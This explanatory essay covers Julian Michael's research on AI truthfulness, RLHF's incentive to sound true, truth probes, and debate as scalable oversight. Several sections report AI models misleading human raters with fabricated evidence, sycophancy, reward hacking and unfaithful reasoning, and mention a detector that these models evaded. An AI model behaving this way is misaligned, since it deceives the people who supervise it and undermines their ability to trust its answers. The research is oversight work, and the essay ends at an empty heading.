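# Julian Michael on truthfulness as a goal for AI systems

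## Why it matters that an AI's answers are true and do not only seem true

Julian Michael researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Most of the dates here come from IQ.wiki's *Key milestones and important events in this wiki's history*, an unsigned timeline. According to the timeline, Michael began a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2015, defended the thesis in August 2022, and became a postdoctoral researcher with Samuel Bowman at New York University (NYU) a month later. Michael became head of the Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab at the data company Scale AI in April 2025 and joined Meta that July. The NYU Center for Data Science's staff profile, *Julian Michael*, gives the NYU job as research scientist and lists truthfulness among Michael's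 research areas. Michael's undated website confirms the Scale AI and Meta posts and describes the current work at Meta as AI safety, evaluation and alignment.

In this work, a truthful system is one whose statements are true and don't merely seem true to the person who checks them. The fullest statement of the problem is in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ask how people supervising an AI can get answers that are "systematically true and don't just superficially seem true" when they can't tell the difference unaided. Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein share first authorship, so the argument belongs to all of them.

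### Truthful, honest, misleading

People often use "truthful" and "honest" interchangeably. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, pull them apart, and add a third term, "undeluded", for a system with no false beliefs. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

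Put honesty and freedom from delusion together and truthfulness follows: whatever the system states it believes, and whatever it believes is true. Honesty without the other condition guarantees very little, since a sincere system can be wrong. (A system that has no beliefs and never says anything passes all three tests, so it has to be useful as well.)

Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to truthfulness than to honesty, for two reasons. First, checking a statement against the world is hard, but checking it against a neural network's beliefs requires an account of what those beliefs are, and nobody has a settled one. Second, if training rewards a certain falsehood and also penalises the system for stating what it doesn't believe, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood.

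Neither property rules out misleading someone. Suppose a house buyer asks an AI system whether the basement is dry. It replies that the owners repainted the basement in March, that an inspector found no standing water in June, and that the street lies outside the official flood zone. Each statement is true and the system believes each one, but it leaves out that the basement flooded in two of the last three springs. The buyer comes away wrongly believing that the basement stays dry.

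The reply is truthful and honest by the definitions above. Evans and colleagues deal with such cases by distinguishing narrow from broad truthfulness. Narrow truthfulness only requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods. Broad truthfulness also requires it not to mislead with true statements, to be informative, and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They want broadly truthful systems but propose the narrow version as the standard, because nobody can write a precise rule for the broad one. They suggest follow-up questions to recover some of what the narrow standard leaves out. The buyer could ask whether a day of independent research would change the picture. A narrowly truthful system would then have to say yes or decline to answer, and declining should make the buyer suspicious. This helps only if the buyer thinks to ask and the system answers the second question truthfully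 too.

Michael and colleagues don't use these terms when they set out their problem, but their concern is clearly wider than narrow truthfulness. They worry about false claims, misleading explanations, and selective use of evidence, and the basement case is an example of the last.

### What happens when training rewards approval

The buyer would probably give the basement reply a good rating, and developers rely heavily on ratings to shape these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs get high predicted scores. RLHF has made language models far more useful, but Michael and colleagues argue in three steps that it has a weakness.

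A language model draws on more text than any one supervisor could read, so it may come to answer questions that its supervisors cannot, and perhaps to produce knowledge nobody had. This makes the technology attractive, but it also makes it hard for supervisors to tell whether the model's answers are true or only seem true.

Raters can only reward an answer for seeming true after whatever checking they manage to do, whether or not the answer is true. This makes no difference for questions that are easy to check, such as what the capital of France is.

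On questions where raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF, in the paper's words, "will train models to merely *sound* truthful", whether or not they are.

As an invented example, suppose a model can answer medical questions in either a cautious style or an assured style with tidy supporting detail. Of 100 cautious answers, 70 are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for 56 + 12 = 68 approvals. Of 100 assured answers, only 60 are right, but raters approve 90% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, for 54 + 30 = 84 approvals. Training on approval therefore pushes the model towards the assured style, which gives ten more wrong answers per hundred. A developer who watches only the approval rate sees a 16-point improvement.

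More generally, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the rate at which raters approve right answers, and *b* the rate at which they approve wrong ones. Then

approval = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With *a* and *b* fixed, each additional percentage point of accuracy raises approval by *a* − *b* percentage points. When raters are good at telling true answers from false ones, this creates a strong incentive to be right. When they cannot tell them apart at all, *a* equals *b*, *p* drops out of the formula, and approval can rise only if answers become more convincing.

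This is why Evans and colleagues don't contradict Michael when they list RLHF among the methods that might make AI more truthful. RLHF might well do so on questions that people can check. Their example of a person who can't check a claim is a hunter-gatherer asked to assess whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

The argument shows that the reward stops favouring truth on questions raters can't judge, but it doesn't prove that models will say false things there. A model might learn to be accurate on questions raters can check and stay accurate on the rest. The reward wouldn't penalise this, but it wouldn't reinforce it either, and Michael and colleagues think subtle mistakes and deceptive arguments will become harder to spot as models improve.

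Scalable oversight is the task of supervising an AI on work whose results the supervisor cannot check unaided. In a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said the NYU group wanted a method for getting language models to answer, reliably and correctly, factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Bowman considered it acceptable for many questions to stay unresolved, as long as people could trust the answers they did get. For example, a model's list of candidate drug molecules for a new disease is of little use if nobody knows why the model chose them and the model is often wrong. Bowman also gave a safety reason, which was that many of the worst scenarios involving deceptive AI depend on the system convincing people of things that aren't true. The group's main proposal was debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers in front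 of a human judge.

### How large is the gap between experts and everyone else?

The argument needs questions that a capable, motivated person cannot check. One might doubt that many exist, given a search engine and some patience.

Michael worked on a relevant test set, Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A (GPQA), which Rein led and the group released in late 2023. According to Bowman, people with PhD-level training in subfields of biology, chemistry and physics wrote multiple-choice questions, and the team confirmed that others in the same subfield could answer them. The team then gave the questions to writers from different fields. Physicists, for example, generally did poorly on chemistry questions, even after searching the web and skimming papers for half an hour or more. These writers were highly educated and had internet access, so they were better placed than the typical rater.

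GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 39% on GPQA with the help of search. In 2023, GPQA showed a gap between human experts and non-experts, and the AI had not yet reached the experts' level. Later models have scored far higher. Someone who knows no chemistry and asks a chatbot a chemistry question is now in roughly the position that Michael and colleagues described as a future problem.

However, GPQA does not show that non-experts are persuaded by wrong answers. A physicist who can't work out the right answer might still rightly doubt a bad argument for a wrong one.

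### Do raters get fooled?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this directly. They compared how people judged a model's output before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. For the passage questions, they started with Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate answers and arguments that Michael and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators hired online could consult the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model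 they were judging.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from earlier human verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

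Correctness, *p* in the formula above, barely changed in any of the three, while *b* rose by 18 to 24 points. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator cited statistics the model had made up as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators thought to write. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that works on a model's internal activity. It had caught almost every faulty program from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models.

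The study's design gives reasons for caution. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read, so evaluators with only three minutes relied heavily on the model's argument. This reasonably approximates a supervisor who lacks expertise, but not a careful supervisor with time. In the programming task, the reward came from an automatic check rather than human ratings, though Wen and colleagues chose the check because it resembled how people tested code.

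Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a more serious objection. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings, because the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Wen and colleagues had reported that the same training method made the model more accurate when it rewarded actual correctness. That result shows that a model trained this way can learn from a good reward, but it leaves open whether the rewards in the main experiments resembled those developers use.

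So the figures in the table are not a reliable guide to what ordinary RLHF does. The broader argument still holds, and Chandna and colleagues say explicitly that they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Michael and colleagues made their case a year before this experiment, citing sycophancy, the tendency of models to echo the opinions they infer their users hold. There is still no trustworthy estimate of how large the effect is.

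### Checking the reasons instead

A supervisor who can't check an answer may not be able to rely on the model's stated reasoning either, though current models will write out their steps on request. In 2023, Miles Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that this reasoning can omit what actually drove the answer. Like the basement reply, such an explanation can leave out what mattered even if each step looks fine.

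A follow-up paper addresses this omission. The bibliography *Julian Michael* on the site csauthors lists it as *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, dated June 2025. "Chain of thought" is the usual name for those written-out steps. The goal in its title is modest, because a model that writes down that it is exploiting a flaw in its reward is still exploiting it, but a person reading the steps can now see this.

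### Knowing more and reporting what one knows

In 2020, in a long exchange on the forum LessWrong, Michael argued against a version of the idea that better models will solve all this by making fewer mistakes. The exchange was about forecasts for larger successors to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, expected a system with near-perfect scores on standard language tests to be able to automate many specific tasks, such as customer service and research assistance. Michael was sceptical, and remarked that knowing exactly what we want and being able to specify it is basically the condition for automating something with traditional software. Finnveden countered that machine learning only requires people to recognise the right result when they see it. For example, no hand-written program identifies birds as well as a trained model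 does.

Michael answered that the point was best explained "in terms of alignment and not correctness". If a system is meant to recognise birds, for example, someone has to decide whether cartoon birds or pictures of birds count, and whether the system should tell individual birds apart so that they can be counted. A model can score 90% on an image test even if nobody has settled these questions. Michael wrote that more powerful machine learning makes useful systems easier to build but is "in some way orthogonal to the alignment problem".

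That reply is about automating jobs and doesn't mention truth or deception, so applying it to truthfulness is an inference, though a small one. RLHF depends on Finnveden's condition that people can recognise success when they see it, and this condition fails on questions where raters can't recognise a true answer. Giving a system more knowledge doesn't fix this. A system that has read the flood records can give the house buyer a better answer, but it can also choose better which record to leave out. A high score on GPQA shows that a model can pick the right option when the examiners have the answer key, but not whether it would give the same answer to someone who has no key and rewards whatever sounds best.

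## Why learning from text does not give a model a standard of truth

A language model first learns by predicting text, usually the next word, before anyone rates its answers. Researchers were arguing about how much this stage could teach well before Michael worked on debate. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) claimed that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Michael took up their argument the same year in a long blog essay, *To Dissect an Octopus*, which is mostly about meaning but includes a short argument about facts that bears directly on truthfulness.

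### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use *e* to communicate. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. Training text contains only the *e*'s. In their view, more text doesn't help, because nothing in it determines which *i* goes with which *e*.

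Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, living on separate islands and exchanging messages over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has never seen any of the things they discuss. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar-looking messages. Then a bear attacks, A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. (When Bender and Koller tried a message like this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!")

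Michael thinks the story was meant to show what B has and the octopus lacks, but many readers treated it as an exam and asked whether the octopus might pass. He still develops their case in full. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a testable question about their behaviour. If the test consists only of producing text, it is odd to rule out in advance that a system could learn to pass it from text. Bender and Koller are then left with the claim that the system will eventually fail some test, which success on any particular test cannot refute.

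Michael then asks how much meaning text leaves out. Suppose the octopus has worked out where every colour word falls between light and dark, warm and cool, and saturated and washed out, without knowing what any of those words refer to. It then swims to the surface, and A demonstrates those six qualities. Now it can use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land."

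The other example is about the programming language Java. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run, could not work out a program's output. But programmers also write unit tests, lines of code that state what a function should return. After `assertEquals(square(7),` the next text is almost always 49, so a model that predicts this text well is in effect running the function. Bender and Koller accepted that unit tests carry some information about meaning, but thought a developer would have to equip the model to interpret them. Michael replied that the model encounters the tests anyway when it predicts the next word.

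On this reading the thesis is narrow, and one of its predictions held up poorly. Bender and Koller doubted that any pure language model could do simple arithmetic, but the blogger Gwern Branwen soon got correct answers from GPT-3. Current models can do far more, although developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so their abilities don't show what text alone can teach.

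### Predicting a sentence is not vouching for it

Michael nevertheless thought Bender and Koller were right about something important. If the cases programmers choose to test are systematically skewed, a model may be unable to separate the programmers' habits from the way Java works. Text about the world has the same problem, because people don't write down a fair sample of what is true.

For example, the linguist Allyson Ettinger asked BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, to complete "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". For the first, its top guesses were bird, robin, person, hunter and pigeon. For the second, they were robin, bird, penguin, man and fly. Ettinger concluded that BERT could not rank true completions above false ones in negative sentences like the second.

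Michael suggested, more charitably, that nobody had trained BERT to state truths. It had learned which words tend to appear, and people often mention what is unusual or false because the obvious isn't worth saying. "Pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". Michael added that even a model that somehow reproduced a human atom for atom would fail a test of whether its predicted text was factual. A false completion is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, and it takes more than a true one to show that the model is aiming at truth.

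By 2020, researchers had found that they could fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer trivia questions, and that it would then give correct answers that were not in those examples. It was tempting to conclude that the model stored facts. Michael pointed out that one could just as well describe it as storing any of these:

- what encyclopedias usually report
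- what most people believe, including common sense
- what American public schools teach
- what the news reports

Each overlaps heavily with the truth and with the other three, but they all differ in places. Michael saw no reason to think that a model distinguishes clearly between them or gives real facts a special status. A user can't simply ask the model for the facts, because "the entire job of defining a fact is up to you".

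Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions, and the popular answer is correct for 970 of them. If the answer key is accurate, a model that always gives the popular answer scores 97%, and one that always gives the correct answer scores 100%. Only the other 30 questions distinguish the two models. If whoever wrote the key shares the popular beliefs about those 30, the scores swap and training favours the model that gives popular answers.

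Learning meaning in Bender and Koller's sense would not give a model a standard of truth. They warn against confusing what speakers intend with what is true, since speakers make mistakes and tell lies. A model could recover the intent behind every sentence, including the lies, without being able to tell which sentences are true.

In the essay, Michael calls facts possibly one of the easiest cases, since people can check them objectively and collect them in large numbers. But even a checkable question can have more than one true answer. For AmbigQA, a dataset also from 2020, Sewon Min, Michael and two colleagues collected the different plausible answers to ambiguous questions and rewrote the question to fit each answer. For example, "When did the film come out?" has one answer for the festival premiere and another for the general release, and whoever builds the answer key decides whether to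 accept both.

### Do models mark true statements anyway?

Researchers have since looked inside models for the special status that Michael saw no reason to expect. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to separate statements that people have labelled true from those labelled false. They often score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

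There is a plausible reason why predicting text would produce such a signal. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that in a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that registers one falsehood can therefore make a better guess about what comes next. To study this, they trained a small network on pairs of claims. With probability ρ both claims were correct, and otherwise both were filled in at random. When there are many possible fillings, keeping track of which case applies reduces the network's error on the second claim by

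H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is one bit when half the pairs are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network first memorised the correct claims and much later came to represent true and false pairs differently.

That is the kind of reason Michael thought was missing, but "truth" in this experiment just means the claim that appears most often in the training data. By the same mechanism, a falsehood that most texts repeated would count as true.

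Results on popular misconceptions are harder to reconcile with the essay. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that lead people into common errors. Methods that judge correctness from a model's outputs scored between 0.44 and 0.64, because the model confidently gave the popular wrong answer. Probes of its internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.94, so they can use the model's activations to distinguish what is true from what is widely believed, even when the model answers wrongly. However, these probes learned from answers that people had already labelled, and a method that searches for truth without labels scored lower, at 0.54 to 0.85.

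*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier with access only to the words does little better than chance on most of the standard true-or-false datasets, so the probes are picking up on more than wording. But what they pick up depends on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in. In the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes classified these statements almost perfectly but got nearly all of them wrong once they contained "not", a failure similar to BERT's in the robin example. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, but probes remained unreliable when checking a statement took several steps of counting or arithmetic.

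Another difficulty is that "true" applies to many kinds of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics or fiction worked well on the other four. A probe can therefore classify both "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and a correct statement of water's boiling point as true, so someone who wants only facts about the real world still has to specify that.

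The same probes almost completely failed on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and the probes scored about 0.55 at telling these from cases in which it kept its answer. For Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before it was trained to be a chatbot and 0.62 afterwards. This is a problem for the hope that probes could replace human judgement, because flattering the user is one of the main things that training on approval might encourage. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well, including on sycophancy, but the researchers had to supply labelled examples of sycophancy to build it.

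Training can also change what the signal marks as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 artificial documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Afterwards, standard probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were much harder to implant. A stricter probe, built to find the implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

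Role-play has a much weaker effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The training raised the probes' score for the figures' outdated beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The researchers caution that their probes may be measuring how likely a statement is to appear, or how coherent it is.

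Michael's doubt that models treat facts specially now looks too strong, at least for simple facts. His practical point has held up better, since the signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones partly depends on the training documents, and the most reliable way to find it is to use statements that someone has already labeled true or false.

### From meaning to alignment

In 2022 Michael led a survey of NLP researchers that covered both language understanding and the risks of AI (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*). Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They made up about 5% of those eligible.

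Of the survey respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. On average, respondents had predicted that 49% would agree. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. The 51% figure may also overstate support for the text-only view, because Americans were overrepresented and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe.

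36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder wording. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, while respondents had expected 47% to think so. Michael had argued in the essay, as in the LessWrong exchange, that smarter models don't help with a problem nobody can yet state precisely.

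This concern continues in Michael's alignment work, which Michael describes on a personal website as approaching alignment through task formulation, data collection and evaluation. In both periods, the standard of truth has to come from the people who train and supervise the model. Michael could call facts an easy case in the essay because people can check them, but the later argument about RLHF starts from questions they can't check. This connection is an inference from reading the works together, and Michael does not draw it in the essay.

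How Michael writes about models did change. The essay says that one can't remove a language model's harmful beliefs "because it doesn't have beliefs", and that it only models its training data. The 2023 debate paper describes experts with access to a truth that the judge lacks. Other researchers have also become more willing to talk about models' beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, counts a model as believing something if its answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models are more consistent. The 2023 position doesn't require models to have beliefs, though. A model can find the relevant evidence and argue from it whether or not it believes anything, and the judge's task is to work out which answer the evidence supports.

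## Debate as a way for a judge to find the true answer

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate and rewarding them only for winning. They thought a second expert could help the judge, provided it had a reason to attack the first expert's answer.

### Why an opponent might help

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's reply would have chosen wrongly. The judge sees only the few points that two strong opponents thought would decide the matter, not a full list of facts about beaches and weather.

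Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater facing an able opponent does best by telling the truth, and systems that practise against copies of themselves should learn to be truthful. Michael and colleagues adopt this argument and also make it conditional on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

In some games the claim is provably true. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only test one number at a time. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the complexity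 class PSPACE this way. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof.

Requiring perfect debaters is demanding, because in the original theory the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

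Unlike a judge who tests a number for primality, human judges make mistakes. They tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could exploit this. The debaters must be about equally able, and the honest one has to find the flaw in its opponent's argument and explain it. Training has to get close to the best possible play, or a dishonest strategy could survive because no opponent has learned to answer it. The judge also needs some evidence that a debater can't fake, such as seeing the coin in a debate about whether it landed heads.

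### Judges who could not read the story

Nobody can directly test whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than any human. Researchers therefore use sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They give non-experts a method for supervising a more knowledgeable system and see whether they reach the level of human experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people chatted with an unreliable model. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

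Michael and colleagues used skilled humans in place of a future AI. Each question was about a science-fiction short story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge saw two possible answers, and each debater defended one. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted real quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. General knowledge was little help because the stories were fiction, and judges nearly always started close to 50%.

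The comparison procedure, consultancy, has one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time and gets twice as much space as each debater. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, since no one contradicts the expert.

Nineteen people took part, among them 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team and six of the researchers. GPT-4 also played the expert in some sessions, but all the judges were human. There were 413 sessions:

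| Experts and procedure | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The gap between human debate and human consultancy was ten points, and a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two were equally good (p = 0.04). Debate also took fewer rounds, and debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

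Judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions.

When skilled humans argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that debate will become more useful as models become more persuasive. But neither change was statistically significant by itself, so the trend was still mostly a hypothesis.

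Michael and his co-authors also labelled the causes of judges' errors in the human sessions, sometimes giving more than one cause per session. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third of the debate errors, the judge had stopped after one round or right after switching sides, before anyone could respond. Better debaters and more patient judges could prevent many of the debate errors, whereas a more skilled dishonest consultant would only hide evidence better. But there were only about 25 errors in each condition, so a single session changes these figures by about four percentage points.

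The researchers acknowledged flaws in the design. They began collecting data in February 2023 but only introduced consultancy in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July, and the group of debaters changed during the study, so some of the difference between conditions could come from who took part or how much practice they had. Several sessions also used the same story, although the statistical test treats sessions as independent. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems.

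When someone posted the paper on LessWrong, one commenter called it a de facto negative result, because only one comparison between conditions was significant, and barely so. Michael replied that the result was positive. Human debate against human consultancy was the comparison the group had cared about from the start, though he acknowledged that they hadn't corrected for multiple tests and wished they had more data. Each human debate took about two hours. The gap in expertise was also small, about half an hour's reading, and a persistent judge could learn a lot by questioning a consultant.

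The commenter also suggested that academics would present any result as a success. That seems unfair here, since members of the same group had already published two studies in which short debates did not help. In those studies, judges could skim the story themselves and debaters could reply at most once. Michael argues convincingly that the new result is positive, but a p-value of 0.04 with known flaws in the controls is still modest evidence. The two best judges, Michael and a co-author, got all 36 of their debates right, but they knew the procedure better than an ordinary judge would.

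### What the judge's score rewards

Michael and colleagues ranked judges by the score

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 0, a judge who says 50% scores −1, and one who gives the right answer only 5% scores −4.32. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

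The second term makes judges weigh the value of another round against a penalty of 0.05. A judge who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages −0.72. At 85% the average is −0.61, so a round that produces this improvement is worth the penalty. Going from 95% to 96% gains only about 0.04, so the judge should stop.

The score depends on calibration, the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. Judges were better calibrated in human debate than in the other conditions, but they were still overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. If they had all said exactly 95%, their average before the turn penalty would have been

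0.88 × log₂(0.95) + 0.12 × log₂(0.05) ≈ −0.58.

If they had said 88%, their average score would have been about −0.53. The loss grows quickly with confidence, and at 99% the average would have been −0.81. This helps explain the low scores in the table. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1, and only human debate did better than that on average.

### Training models to win

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters on the same kind of task. Their models wrote several versions of an argument, up to 16 in the main tests, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% with no help. An AI judge became more accurate when the researchers made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate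 when they made consultants more persuasive.

The trend matters more than the averages for someone who hopes to train AI systems this way, because training would keep pushing the debaters to become more persuasive. But in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an October talk, Michael (2024) pointed out a problem with the consultancy half of the trend. The AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made the judge very easy to exploit.

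In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) dealt with this by training the judge too. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier studies until its confidence was better calibrated. The debater was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that argued against copies of itself. Each turn, it wrote two speeches and was trained to favour the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The researchers never told the debater which answer was correct.

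After the debaters were trained, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, a small but clearly significant gain. Training a consultant in the same way made it more convincing but produced no similar trend in the judge's accuracy. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as much text from the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

Arnesen and colleagues then added a stronger baseline called double consultancy. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both. Averaged over the stages of training, accuracy was 68% with one consultant, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge reading a case for each side. Debates with a single turn, in which neither debater could reply to the other, were as accurate as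 those with two turns.

This is a problem for the original argument that lies lose because opponents refute them. Either these small models were bad at refutation or the judge didn't benefit from it. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent may still help during training, because claims without evidence look weaker next to a well-supported case.

The other difficulty is that all three studies hid the story from the judge. Any accurate quotation is useful to someone who hasn't read the story, and Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see everything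 the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues add that consultancy is probably an easy baseline, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In the talk, Michael called these results "a little bit disappointing" and said the field needed more evidence. Michael thought current models were not very good at debating or judging, and that making debate competitive might take as much human feedback as developers already put into RLHF. A more basic gap was that nobody had shown that debate could train a model to give more accurate answers itself, although the experiments had made supervisors more accurate.

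### Arguments nobody can check, and judges who are easy to sway

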